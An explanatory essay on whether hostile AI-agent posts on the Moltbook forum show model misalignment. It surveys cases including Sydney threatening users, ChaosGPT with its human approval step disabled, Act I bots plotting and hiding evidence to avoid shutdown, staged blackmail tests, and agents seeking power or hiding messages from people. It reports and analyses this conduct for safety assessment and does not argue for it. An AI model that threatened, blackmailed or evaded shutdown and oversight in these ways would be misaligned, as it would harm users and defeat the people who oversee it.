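# Hostile talk among AI agents as evidence of misalignment

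## Agent forums and the question of misalignment

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. It works much like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, while people just read. On 31 January 2026, three days after the forum opened, one of its top posts was "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", credited to an agent named "Evil". The Express Tribune's news report *Moltbook* quotes the lines "Humans are a failure. Humans are made of rot and greed". The manifesto went on to call for human extinction. The Standard's *AI social network Moltbook hosts 15m bots* also reports a complaint that humans had used AI as slaves and the sentence "We are the new gods." The post drew tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and in one of the few replies another agent mocked it as edgy.

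The manifesto hurt nobody, but the language models behind such agents also answer people's email and write software, often with little supervision. A risk assessor, who may work for the model's developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator, has to judge whether the models are safe to use that way. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the manifesto is evidence about what the underlying model would do.

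### Models, agents and personas

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token may be a word or a piece of one. To produce writing, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human writing, which includes Reddit threads and novels about robot uprisings. They then train it further to answer like a helpful assistant. The model itself does not remember earlier conversations, so anything particular to the situation has to be in the text that the software supplies, known as the context.

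An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. When the model's output contains a request to run a command or fetch a web page, the surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The agent can therefore act as well as write. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, which connects a model the user chooses to the user's files and messaging apps. An agent's operator is the person who sets it up, pays for it and can instruct it. "Agent talk" here means anything agents write to one another on a forum or other shared channel.

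Many agents can share one model. *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that Anthropic's model Claude powered many of the agents on Moltbook. The agent named "Evil" and the agent that mocked its manifesto could have been the same model with different instructions. Two such agents differ largely in persona, the character a model presents. Training, instructions and context all help set the persona. Role-play is output that continues a character or genre suggested by the context.

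For these reasons, a single output is weak evidence of a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. If a model writes a murderer's monologue for a novelist, nobody would infer much about the model from it. Finding a disposition requires varying the circumstances, for example by renaming the agent, deleting its personality file, or moving it from a forum to a customer-service desk, and checking whether the hostility persists. A forum post shows how an agent behaved in only one set of circumstances, most of which the reader can't see.

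### What an assessor has to estimate

Misalignment is a disposition to pursue ends that the model's developers and users did not intend and would reject. This definition excludes some alarming behaviour. An agent that writes a manifesto because its operator asked for one is doing what its user wanted, so even if the developer objects, the problem is misuse. An agent that deletes the wrong folder through incompetence is not misaligned either.

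A misalignment risk assessment has to estimate a model's tendency, capability and opportunity to cause harm. Tendency is how likely the model is to pursue harmful ends, and in what circumstances. Capability matters because a model that tries to copy itself to another server but cannot work out how poses little danger of doing so. Opportunity depends on the tools, passwords and supervision that people give the agent. Serious harm requires all three. A hostile post is at most evidence of tendency. It does not show that the agent has the skill to break into a computer or the access it would need.

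How far the post should move the estimate depends on a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the model is misaligned, divided by how probable it is if the model is not. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an assessor starts with a 1% probability that a model is misaligned, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a misaligned model would produce a manifesto somewhere on such a forum with probability 0.9, and a well-behaved one with probability 0.3. A manifesto is then three times as likely if the model is misaligned, so seeing one raises the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. If well-behaved models would produce one just as often, the estimate should stay at 1%, however unpleasant the text. These figures are invented, but they show that an assessor needs to know how often such posts would appear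 anyway, which depends first on how a post comes to exist.

### How a Moltbook post comes about

An OpenClaw agent begins as a folder of text files on its operator's machine. OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* describes the standard set: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, USER.md describes the owner, dated memory files serve as a diary, and SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries. At the start of a session, OpenClaw inserts the main files into the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before any conversation. The operator picks the model and the agent's name, and can write anything in SOUL.md. This is the first point at which a human can shape the agent's words, and probably the easiest to overlook, since forum readers see the agent's posts but not the file.

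If an operator doesn't write a personality for an OpenClaw agent, the agent gets the default *SOUL.md template*, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The template tells the agent to have opinions and closes by inviting it to update the file as it learns who it is. A sentence in SOUL.md may therefore come from the operator, OpenClaw's developers or the agent's own earlier output. For operators who want a sharper personality, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* supplies a prompt that has the agent rewrite its own file to include strong opinions, avoid hedging, allow swearing where it is effective and remove every rule that sounds corporate. Nothing in either text is hostile to people, and the template tells the agent to treat its access to someone's life with respect. But a default agent arrives at the forum with instructions to work out who it is, which partly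 explains why so many posts were about that.

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Willison (2026) described how an agent joins the site. The operator sends the agent one message with a link to a file on Moltbook's website called SKILL.md, and the agent follows the installation instructions in the file. It registers a name and a description, then receives a secret key and a link for its owner, who posts a tweet to claim the agent.

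The people who run Moltbook also shape what agents write, through the instruction file they distribute, SKILL.md. Most of the file lists commands for posting, commenting and voting, but version 1.7.0 also suggests content, with lines such as "Start discussions about AI topics". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) attributes the agents' habit of writing about "my human", which many readers found touching or sinister, to the use of that phrase in the platform's own instructions.

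The same file tells the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent at intervals without a human prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, in a version from May 2026, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts. Each time, the software sends the model a fixed message telling it to read a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. The Moltbook entry on that checklist is conditional: if four or more hours have passed since the last visit, fetch a further set of instructions from Moltbook's website and follow those. Operators can change the interval, the message and the checklist, and one user's copy of the Moltbook instructions, ClawHub's *AyliFox Agent*, has 30 minutes in place of four hours. (OpenClaw has since replaced this arrangement. Under OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, from November 2026, periodic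 checks are ordinary scheduled jobs and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs them.)

Humans can influence an agent at the heartbeat in two ways, even though no one is typing. First, whoever runs the website can rewrite the remote instructions at any time, and thousands of agents will pick up the change within hours. Willison said he hoped the site's owner would never turn malicious or be hacked, and ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, attached a warning for the same reason. Second, the operator's own conversations with the agent can carry over. By default the heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, so the context can include their whole recent conversation, about 100,000 tokens according to the documentation. An operator who spends the evening talking with an agent about machine consciousness may find the next morning that it has posted on the subject without being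 asked.

Once awake, the agent requests a list of recent or popular posts, which the software adds to the context. According to a summary of the remote instructions in Glama's *Moltbook*, the agent also checks its private messages and considers posting if it has not posted for a day. If the model's output contains a new post, the software sends the title and text to Moltbook's server with the secret key.

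The server receives only the text and the key, which don't show whether a model composed the text on its own timer, the operator dictated it, or a person typed the command by hand. Moltbook advertised dictation as a feature in a section of SKILL.md that tells the agent "Your human can prompt you to do anything on Moltbook", with no need to wait for the heartbeat. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security firm Wiz who examined the site, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person posing as one had written a given post. The same weakness exists on 1F916, a newer agent forum that the writer Rheingold (2026) drew attention to in August. Its front page tells human visitors that nothing stops them from posting by hand.

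Agents generate replies in the same way, except that when a second agent starts up and fetches the feed, the first agent's post becomes part of its context, and its model continues from there. A manifesto at the top of the page is therefore a prompt for every agent that loads the page, and whoever wrote it, human or not, influences the replies. Votes also influence replies because they help decide which posts other agents see.

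### The forum's history so far

Schlicht, the entrepreneur behind Moltbook, says he described the idea to an OpenClaw agent he had named Clawd Clawderberg, and the agent wrote the code. The site went live on 28 January 2026, and Li counts more than 150,000 registered agents within 72 hours. On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the platform. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and restarted on 3 February. Li gives both 31 January and 1 February as the start of the outage, but its length fits the later date better. Moltbook cancelled every agent's key before the restart, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Later in February it added a puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person can, but a person can still get past it by giving the puzzle to a model.

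Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the forum, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. It did not disclose the price. Schlicht and his business partner Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, and a spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) praised their "always-on directory" for connecting agents. Meta let existing users stay. The newsletter FutureParty expected this to be temporary, but the forum was still running in late 2026. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026), revised in October, draws on more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents.

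### Three readings

People who saw the same posts drew three different conclusions. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, took the talk as a possible warning, because the way bots talk can be evidence of how well they are aligned, whether or not they are conscious. Tech Brew (2026) took it as role-play, because any forum full of models trained on apocalyptic science fiction would probably produce a destroy-all-humans manifesto eventually. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, set aside what the agents "really" feel and asked whether a post has real causes and effects, such as whether an agent that complains about its work has in fact been doing that work, and whether anything happens afterwards. Which view an assessor should adopt depends largely on matters of fact. If people wrote the hostile posts, there may be no model behaviour to explain. If models wrote them, it matters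 whether group conversation pushes almost any model towards such talk, and whether a model's internal activity differs between playing a hostile character and having hostile aims. It matters even more whether models that write hostile posts go on to act in hostile ways, and what the agents on the forum could have done if they had tried.

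## Earlier cases of AI systems voicing hostile aims

Between 2017 and 2025, at least five AI systems made news by appearing to turn against people. The causes differed despite the similar headlines. In most cases, enough is now known about the cause to compare what people concluded at the time with what actually happened.

### Facebook's negotiating bots, 2017

The oldest case, which involved no hostile words, came from chatbots that researchers at Facebook and the Georgia Institute of Technology were training to bargain. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two bots had to divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each bot had private point values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole pool, and both scored zero if they reported different deals at the end. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people hired online. The resulting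 bots were fluent but gave in too easily, so the researchers added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

The score didn't reward good English, so when the researchers let both bots learn at once, the messages drifted away from human language. Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, gives an example in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*: "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Because the researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, they froze one bot, trained only the other, and followed every four rounds of reinforcement learning with one round of imitating human dialogue.

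The Telegraph, however, reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented a language, and other outlets suggested that the company had acted out of fear. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM later described how the story had grown out of a routine reprogramming. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, objected at the time in a Facebook post quoted by Business Standard. He called the coverage "clickbaity" and pointed out that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "unplugging" an AI. His account has held up. The bots could only send text and propose a division of toy objects.

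The coverage focused on the gibberish and also missed the more interesting result. Lewis and colleagues found that their bots sometimes pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that they could give it up later as a "compromise", although nobody had programmed them to do this. The people in the training data were mostly honest, so a bot that only imitated them would rarely produce a deceptive message. But the researchers also built a version that generated ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score, even if it was a bluff. This deception served the goal the researchers had set, so it was not misalignment in the sense used here. But it did show that training for a score can produce dishonest messages that nobody asked for.

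Batra saw the same pattern in the reaction to Moltbook, telling Kahn that it was like watching "that same movie play out over and over again", with people reading intentions into outputs with ordinary mechanical explanations. Kahn adds that the mechanisms differ. The 2017 bots were still in training, and their shorthand helped them score. Moltbook's agents run on finished models that don't change as they post, so they can't have learned on the forum to request a private channel as a tactic. Kahn reads such requests as role-play drawn from the training data. That data now includes the 2017 stories, which Batra called "an echo of an echo of an echo".

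Kahn's contrast is a little too simple. He wrote that language models get only a tiny part of their training from reinforcement learning, but by early 2026 developers were using a great deal of it to teach models to reason and use tools. A model that learned a tendency that way would still have it when posting on the forum. Still, nobody has shown that the requests for private channels came from such a tendency, and the 2017 case gives no reason to think they did.

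### Sydney, February 2023

Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, ran on an OpenAI model and was threatening users within days. Its best-known conversation was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) explains that he introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and prodded the chatbot to describe its own. It replied that its shadow self, if it had one, would think things like "I'm tired of being controlled by the Bing team" and would want to be free and powerful. According to Fortune (2023), it also told Roose that his spouse didn't love him.

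Microsoft's own explanation fits this conversation well. In *The new Bing & Edge*, its review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. It soon limited conversations to five questions each, as Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* reported.

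But some of Bing's hostility came without a long conversation or a leading question. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, includes a screenshot from a user who had only asked where the film *Avatar 2* was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and eventually wrote, "You have not been a good user". It told someone who had posted its rules on Twitter, "My rules are more important than not harming you". In the comments under the post, one reader pointed out that similar messages did not make ChatGPT or Claude hostile. This comparison keeps the prompts roughly constant and changes the model, which suggests that much of the hostility came from Bing's training or standing instructions and that users' messages only triggered it.

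In the same discussion, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that the cause was Microsoft rushing out an early version of GPT-4 without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage of training, people rate a model's outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Gwern later added that this explanation had been confirmed. Further support comes from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the system needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

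Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft manager on the Bing team, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year, mostly in India and Indonesia, with no complaints of this type. Another commenter then found what appeared to be logs from November 2022. In them, a user wanted to report the chatbot's misbehaviour to its creator, and the chatbot answered that this was futile and that the user was "either desperate or delusional". If the logs are genuine, the fault was visible about three months before the launch.

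Commenters on Hubinger's post were already disputing whether the threats were evidence of harmful aims. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that a model can output "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without internally computing anything about killing anybody. He would count it as evidence if the model produced text that actually got someone killed, or text that it had at least optimised for that purpose. A second commenter replied with a likelihood-ratio argument: people who aren't trying to kill you very rarely say that they are. Somebody answered that an actor playing a villain may say so without trying to kill you. A harmless model trained on fiction and internet quarrels probably writes threats much more often than a harmless person does.

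Sydney never carried out a threat, but it could do little besides search the web and write replies. In its review of the first week, Microsoft listed sending email and booking flights among the features that users were still asking for. Sydney's inaction is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would have done with an email account. Developers later examined that question with other models in staged blackmail tests.

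Hubinger used a weaker standard for misalignment than Wentworth. He called Sydney misaligned because it behaved in ways that Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want, and he blamed poor fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into a product. His judgement has held up, since a search assistant that threatens customers over film times has a fault in how its makers trained or instructed it. The stronger claim that Sydney had its own goals and was pursuing them has no comparable support.

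### ChaosGPT, April 2023

One person who answered Wentworth imagined a future model that could send requests over the internet. If the model wrote a threat, it would continue from text that included the threat, and might write a command next. ChaosGPT appeared about two months later and was a crude trial of this idea. An anonymous operator built it from Auto-GPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop with web search and file storage. The operator described the agent as destructive and power-hungry and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT normally required a person to approve each action, but the operator turned that step off.

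The operator posted videos of the result. The agent searched for the most destructive weapons, saved a note about the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever detonated, and tweeted about it. It tried to enlist a second agent, which ran on the weaker model GPT-3.5 and declined to help. Twitter soon suspended the account. Many people took the episode as a dark joke.

ChaosGPT was a case of misuse and is almost no evidence of misalignment, since its operator had asked for hostility. It did show that safeguards failed to stop OpenAI's model from going along with a plan to kill everyone. The agent also acted on its stated goals by searching for things that would serve them and storing what it found. It was harmless because looking up a bomb does not bring anyone closer to having one. That reassurance applies to the agents of 2023 and weakens as agents become more capable.

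### The Act I revolution, 2024

The source of the hostility is much harder to identify in Act I, a project on the chat service Discord that put several people and many chatbots in the same channels. Its organiser, who uses the name ampdot, described the set-up in a funding request on Manifund, *Act I*. The bots ran on models such as Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B. Some played fictional or historical characters using base models, which have not been trained to behave like an assistant. Three or four people typically took part each day, and ampdot did not leave the bots to talk among themselves unattended. The members were looking for unusual behaviour, including what models do once someone has bypassed their safety training.

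The famous episode rests on one sentence in a viral X post, which ampdot quoted and put at 120,000 views. According to the post, AIs in a Discord plotted a revolution, "got cold feet", and tried to hide the evidence so that humans would not shut them down. ampdot listed it as an example of Act I producing material "adapted to educate the public". Platformer retold the story in 2026, when Moltbook made it topical, and credited Act I to the researcher janus, who was its most active human member.

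That sentence leaves out nearly everything an assessor would want to know, including who first brought up a revolution, which models joined in, and what hiding the evidence involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*, mentions AIs "plotting revolution because of a prompt injection", which may or may not be the same episode. A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. If Mowshowitz had Act I in mind, the plot was closer to ChaosGPT's than to a spontaneous one.

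ampdot's less dramatic observations are of more use. Bots in Act I picked up one another's personalities. Several that ran on Claude 3 Opus came to describe themselves as a single collective agent, although they had different names and prompts and nobody had told them that they shared a model. (Pairs of Claude instances left to talk have their own habit of drifting into spiritual themes.) Refusals spread as well: when Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to do something, other bots began declining too. The group could therefore pull its members towards caution as easily as towards rebellion, and this may be how the revolution ended. Bots that take up a plot and drop it again in the same chat have not shown a stable disposition to do either. ampdot's proposal describes bots that post messages, with no mention of tools for acting outside the chat, and it rated direct harm as unlikely.

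### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in public replies on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". eWeek reported that Grok also linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and insulted Turkey's president, after which the Turkish authorities opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to its content. Sydney lacked the tools to carry out its threats, whereas Grok did harm just by publishing abuse to a large audience.

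xAI gave a fairly exact account of the cause. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought a set of discarded instructions back into use, and these changed how Grok interpreted posts on X. In its apology xAI quoted some of the old lines, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code and published the new system prompt. It also maintained that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes from the apology.

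Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which makes users partly responsible. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and thought Grok's training had probably contributed too.

The timing supports xAI up to a point. If the same model behaves differently after an update, the update very likely triggered the change. But that doesn't rule out the model as a contributing cause. A chatbot permitted to be politically incorrect could write many things, and Grok praised Hitler. A fair test would give the old instructions and the same user posts to other companies' models. If those models produced only crude jokes, the difference would have to come from Grok's training. Without such a comparison,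 the evidence is too weak to call the cause "independent" of the model.

A week later, the name "MechaHitler", which had become a viral meme after Grok's earlier output, reappeared in answers from xAI's newer model, Grok 4. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the meme.

### Whether the cases were noise

Gwern had described a slower version of the same loop for Sydney. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues that the published transcripts became training data, so later models learned Sydney as a character, much as they learn about presidents and the Easter Bunny. By August 2024 people had reported Sydney-like personas in several newer models, and Gwern found the most striking samples in the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A threatening Moltbook post that sounds like Sydney may therefore only be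 an imitation of a famous chatbot, which weakens it as evidence of the model's own aims. But a model that has learned the character can produce it anywhere, including in a program with access to someone's email.

Gwern's larger complaint is about the people who laughed. A warning shot, by definition, hurts nobody, so anyone who wants to ignore it can point out that nothing bad happened. The company patches the product, the public gets used to the joke, and the next case looks even less serious. Sydney fits this description. A cap of five questions made the behaviour harder for users to reach but did not change the model's tendency to behave that way.

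A weakness of the argument is that it can be used to treat any embarrassing output as a warning. In 2017 it would have applied to the supposed secret language, which was a side effect that the researchers already understood. Gwern's examples of danger are mostly about deception and attempts to gain power, whereas Sydney's makers had apparently not finished training it, and Grok's fault came from a batch of old instructions that should have stayed deleted. These are failures of care at the companies, not evidence of a plan, but they matter a good deal to an assessor because a company that ships a hostile search assistant by mistake could ship something worse the same way.

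The violence of the language did not indicate which cases mattered either. ChaosGPT announced the worst intentions of the five, but it was only following its instructions. Sydney's peevish remark about a bad user may be the most useful line, because the user had asked only for film times.

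## The case for treating the talk as a warning

A person can treat Moltbook's hostile posts as a warning without believing that any agent meant them. Companies such as Anthropic train their models not to plot against people, then test whether the training worked. If agents running on those models start plotting on a forum, even without meaning it, the training has failed in that setting.

### Wei Dai's argument

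Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI alignment for many years, makes this case most clearly. Dai was surprised that so few people were asking what Moltbook implied about how hard alignment is, and contrasted two statements published eleven days apart.

On 22 January 2026, just before the forum opened, Jan Leike, a head of alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that agentic misalignment had fallen to "essentially 0" with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, and had stayed there. Anthropic's researchers use the term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working as an agent. The best-known example is a staged test in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

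The other statement came from Alexander on 2 February, after a long tour of the forum. Some agents were producing a fairly good imitation of evil plotting, Alexander wrote, and he expected that the imitation would turn into the real thing if the agents became more competent. Their training ought to prevent that. Either the models would drop the act before it became dangerous, or "you are a lobster" had turned out to be "the magic words that suspend existing alignment techniques". (OpenClaw has a lobster theme, which many of its agents took up.)

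Dai thought the evidence pointed to a failure of developers' techniques under distribution shift, when a model faces situations different from those it was trained on. Developers train models not to plot against people and audit them to check, and Dai doubted that they would deliberately exempt a model that is role-playing evil. Some agents on Moltbook plotted anyway. Dai added that this shift, to a lobster persona and a social network for AIs, was easy to foresee, and that the models had failed before even reaching human-level intelligence.

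Leike's description of automated auditing, which he called the best overall measure available, supports the claim that the audits make no exception for role-play. One AI agent tries to get the model under test to misbehave in a given scenario, and a separate model then judges the transcript. One of his sample scenarios casts the model as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The model is playing an assigned role, but it would presumably still fail if it helped a customer buy something terrible.

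Developers do, however, let models write villains for novelists, and a model could treat a forum full of lobster characters as another piece of fiction. But a novelist has asked for a story and knows that it is one. A forum agent posts under its own name, often without being asked for that particular post, and its readers include other agents that can act on what they read. It is unclear whether a developer's permission to write fiction covers such posts, and Dai's argument would be stronger if a developer had said that it doesn't.

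The contrast with Leike is also less direct than it looks, because his zero refers to harmful actions in staged tests, while Alexander was describing words on a forum. A model could therefore pass every blackmail test and still post hostile messages. Leike called the audits "very imperfect" and said it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude on purpose.

### The replies to Dai

Most who answered Dai disputed that the models had plotted of their own accord. One pointed out that anyone could sign up, so the plotters might be trolls, or agents whose owners had told them to role-play. Posts typed by trolls would not be evidence about any model. If owners had ordered the posts, that would be misuse, as with ChaosGPT, though the model would still have complied.

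Another reply suggested that the evil-looking agents ran on Grok, which the commenter thought was supposed to allow evil role-play. If so, the plotting came from a loosely trained model and would not show that Anthropic's training methods had failed. Somebody objected that OpenClaw had added direct support for Grok only hours earlier, though owners could already use it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Nobody in the discussion had real data on which models the agents used. One commenter cited an estimate from the AI search engine Perplexity that Claude's share was about 85%, but was told that Perplexity had probably made the number up.

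The mix of models matters because some misbehave far more often than others. *From 8B to Frontier* (2026), which reports a later set of agentic misalignment tests, gives misalignment rates of 0–1% in every condition for recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that was already available when Moltbook opened, resorted to blackmail 94% of the time. A small minority of agents running on such a model could have written all the alarming posts while the other agents behaved as their developers intended.

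In the bluntest reply, someone asked whether anyone had died, gone bankrupt or gone to prison because of Moltbook, and why the lobster persona wouldn't just prompt an imitation of *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's science fiction novel featuring uploaded lobsters. The lack of victims is a poor objection, as in Sydney's case, because the agents may only have lacked the means to do harm. The point about *Accelerando* is better, because Dai assumes that writing a plot on a forum is the behaviour developers train against, and a model imitating a novel may be doing something else.

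### Whether safety training survives a change of setting

Three months later, Anthropic published evidence that bears directly on Dai's conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), including Leike, investigated why the Claude 4 models had misbehaved in staged tests such as the blackmail scenario. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat in which the model had no tools, which had been good enough for chatbots but did not carry over to agents.

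Kutasov and colleagues' explanation makes it harder to treat role-play and failed training as rival explanations. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats its prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way AI characters behave in the text it first learned from. They tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 by changing the AI's name in one scenario. The model misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, and significantly more often when it had another name. Almost every agent on Moltbook had another name. If the same effect operated there, the agents were role-playing because their safety training no longer controlled their behavior, which is close to what Dai suspected.

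The paper also qualifies Leike's figure of zero. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after Anthropic trained it on invented scenarios that resembled the test, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. It also reports new kinds of agentic misalignment in other simulated settings, in models from several companies.

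Yet the same research gives some evidence that safety training can carry over to new settings. Kutasov and colleagues trained a version of Sonnet 4 on chats in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, with no tools and no threat to the AI. This reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests as much as training on 28 times as much text modelled on those tests, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Anthropic has used such methods since Opus 4.5, which came out two months before Moltbook. It therefore matters whether a plotting agent ran on Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and a forum post doesn't reveal which.

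None of these experiments measured what agents write to one another, but they show that a clean test result can depend on how closely the test resembles the training. This supports a more modest version of Dai's argument. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model would misbehave as an agent at 10%, then lowers it to 1% after a series of clean audits. If the forum shows that audited behaviour doesn't carry over to new settings, the assessor should give the audits less weight and move the estimate some way back towards 10%. This holds even if the posts are insincere, as long as they come from models that passed the audits and from agents whose owners hadn't asked them to plot.

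### Counting the power-seekers

Dai's argument holds even if only a few such agents exist. PropensityLabs, a group that measures tendencies that could lead AI systems to escape human control, tried to find out how common and influential these agents were. For *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, published when the forum was a few days old, the group had one of Google's Gemini models check each of the 1,000 most upvoted posts for power-seeking. The group defined power-seeking as trying to gain or keep influence in ways that an AI system's designers did not intend. It looked for attempts to gain influence on Moltbook itself and ignored abstract talk about the outside world. Gemini flagged 93 posts.

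| Category | What counted | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Governance capture | Proposals to change the forum's rules or structure so that agents gain authority | 55 |
| Resource seeking | Pursuit of moderator powers, technical access or karma, the forum's running score of votes | 16 |
| Autonomy seeking | Attempts to reduce human oversight or get round moderation | 8 |
| Self-preservation | Resistance to bans or deletion | 7 |
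| Concealment | Codes, encryption and other ways of hiding messages from people | 7 |

The 93 posts came from 65 authors, but one agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of them. It was recruiting for a "Coalition" that would coordinate without human oversight, and it announced a shared pool of computing resources that would free agents from limits set by "biological gatekeepers". Flagged posts drew about 1.5 times as many upvotes as other posts and twice as many comments. The 65 authors, about 0.5% of all agents, had received 64.3% of all upvotes on the platform. PropensityLabs also checked whether agents exposed to power-seeking posts started to write their own, and found no sign that they did.

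Much of what the judge flagged is ordinary forum politics. By then Moltbook had about 15,000 communities, and someone was bound to propose rules for running them. Under these categories, a plan for agents to moderate a discussion board can count as governance capture, and a strategy for collecting karma counts as resource seeking, though many Reddit users also try to collect karma.

PropensityLabs did not report checking Gemini's verdicts against human ones. A similar analysis on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, shows why such a check matters. Its author used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to check 1,000 of the 16,844 posts collected on 31 January for 48 traits relevant to safety. The most common was a desire for self-improvement, which the model flagged in 52.5% of posts. The author described this as a wake-up call and an early sign of networked behaviour that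 could one day lead to runaway progress in AI.

Less than two weeks later, the author withdrew the results as uninterpretable. Repeating the classification with other models had changed the figures for several traits by 20 to 30 percentage points. The desire for self-improvement was one of them, though it often stayed in the top ten. The author thought that a day of building a set of checked examples would have caught the problem before publication, and in May set the corrected analysis aside for other work. Even an accurate count would have needed careful interpretation. An agent that wants a better memory so that it stops forgetting its owner's instructions has a desire for self-improvement that its owner would probably welcome.

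Gemini may be a better judge than GPT-4.1 nano, and PropensityLabs used fewer and more specific categories. But "governance capture" is at least as open to interpretation as "self-improvement", so the figure of 93 could be much too high or much too low.

### What the votes were worth

The 64.3% figure is the weakest part of the study. PropensityLabs also reports that flagged agents had about twice the karma of other agents. If that comparison uses averages, the flagged 0.5% of agents would hold about 1% of all karma, not 64.3%. Both figures can be right only if a few flagged accounts had enormous scores and the comparison used a measure that gives such scores little weight, such as the median.

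At least one account had an enormous score: an agent called Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and quickly received 316,416 upvotes. Alexander pointed out that this was more than the number of agents on the site, and concluded that Shellraiser's owner had found a way to manufacture votes, probably to promote a cryptocurrency named after the agent. The AI Times' *Moltbook security vulnerabilities exposed* describes one such method, a race condition, in which requests sent at almost the same moment get past a check that would stop them if they were sent one at a time. PropensityLabs doesn't say whether its 65 authors included Shellraiser, but an agent that declares itself king is an obvious candidate for governance capture.

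Later data make the early scores look even stranger. *Form Without Function* (2026) covers 1.3 million Moltbook posts. More than half received no upvotes, and the most popular received 7,858. Shellraiser's total is about forty times that maximum. The "Total Purge" manifesto's tens of thousands of upvotes are also well above it, so they probably don't show that the forum's agents approved of exterminating humanity.

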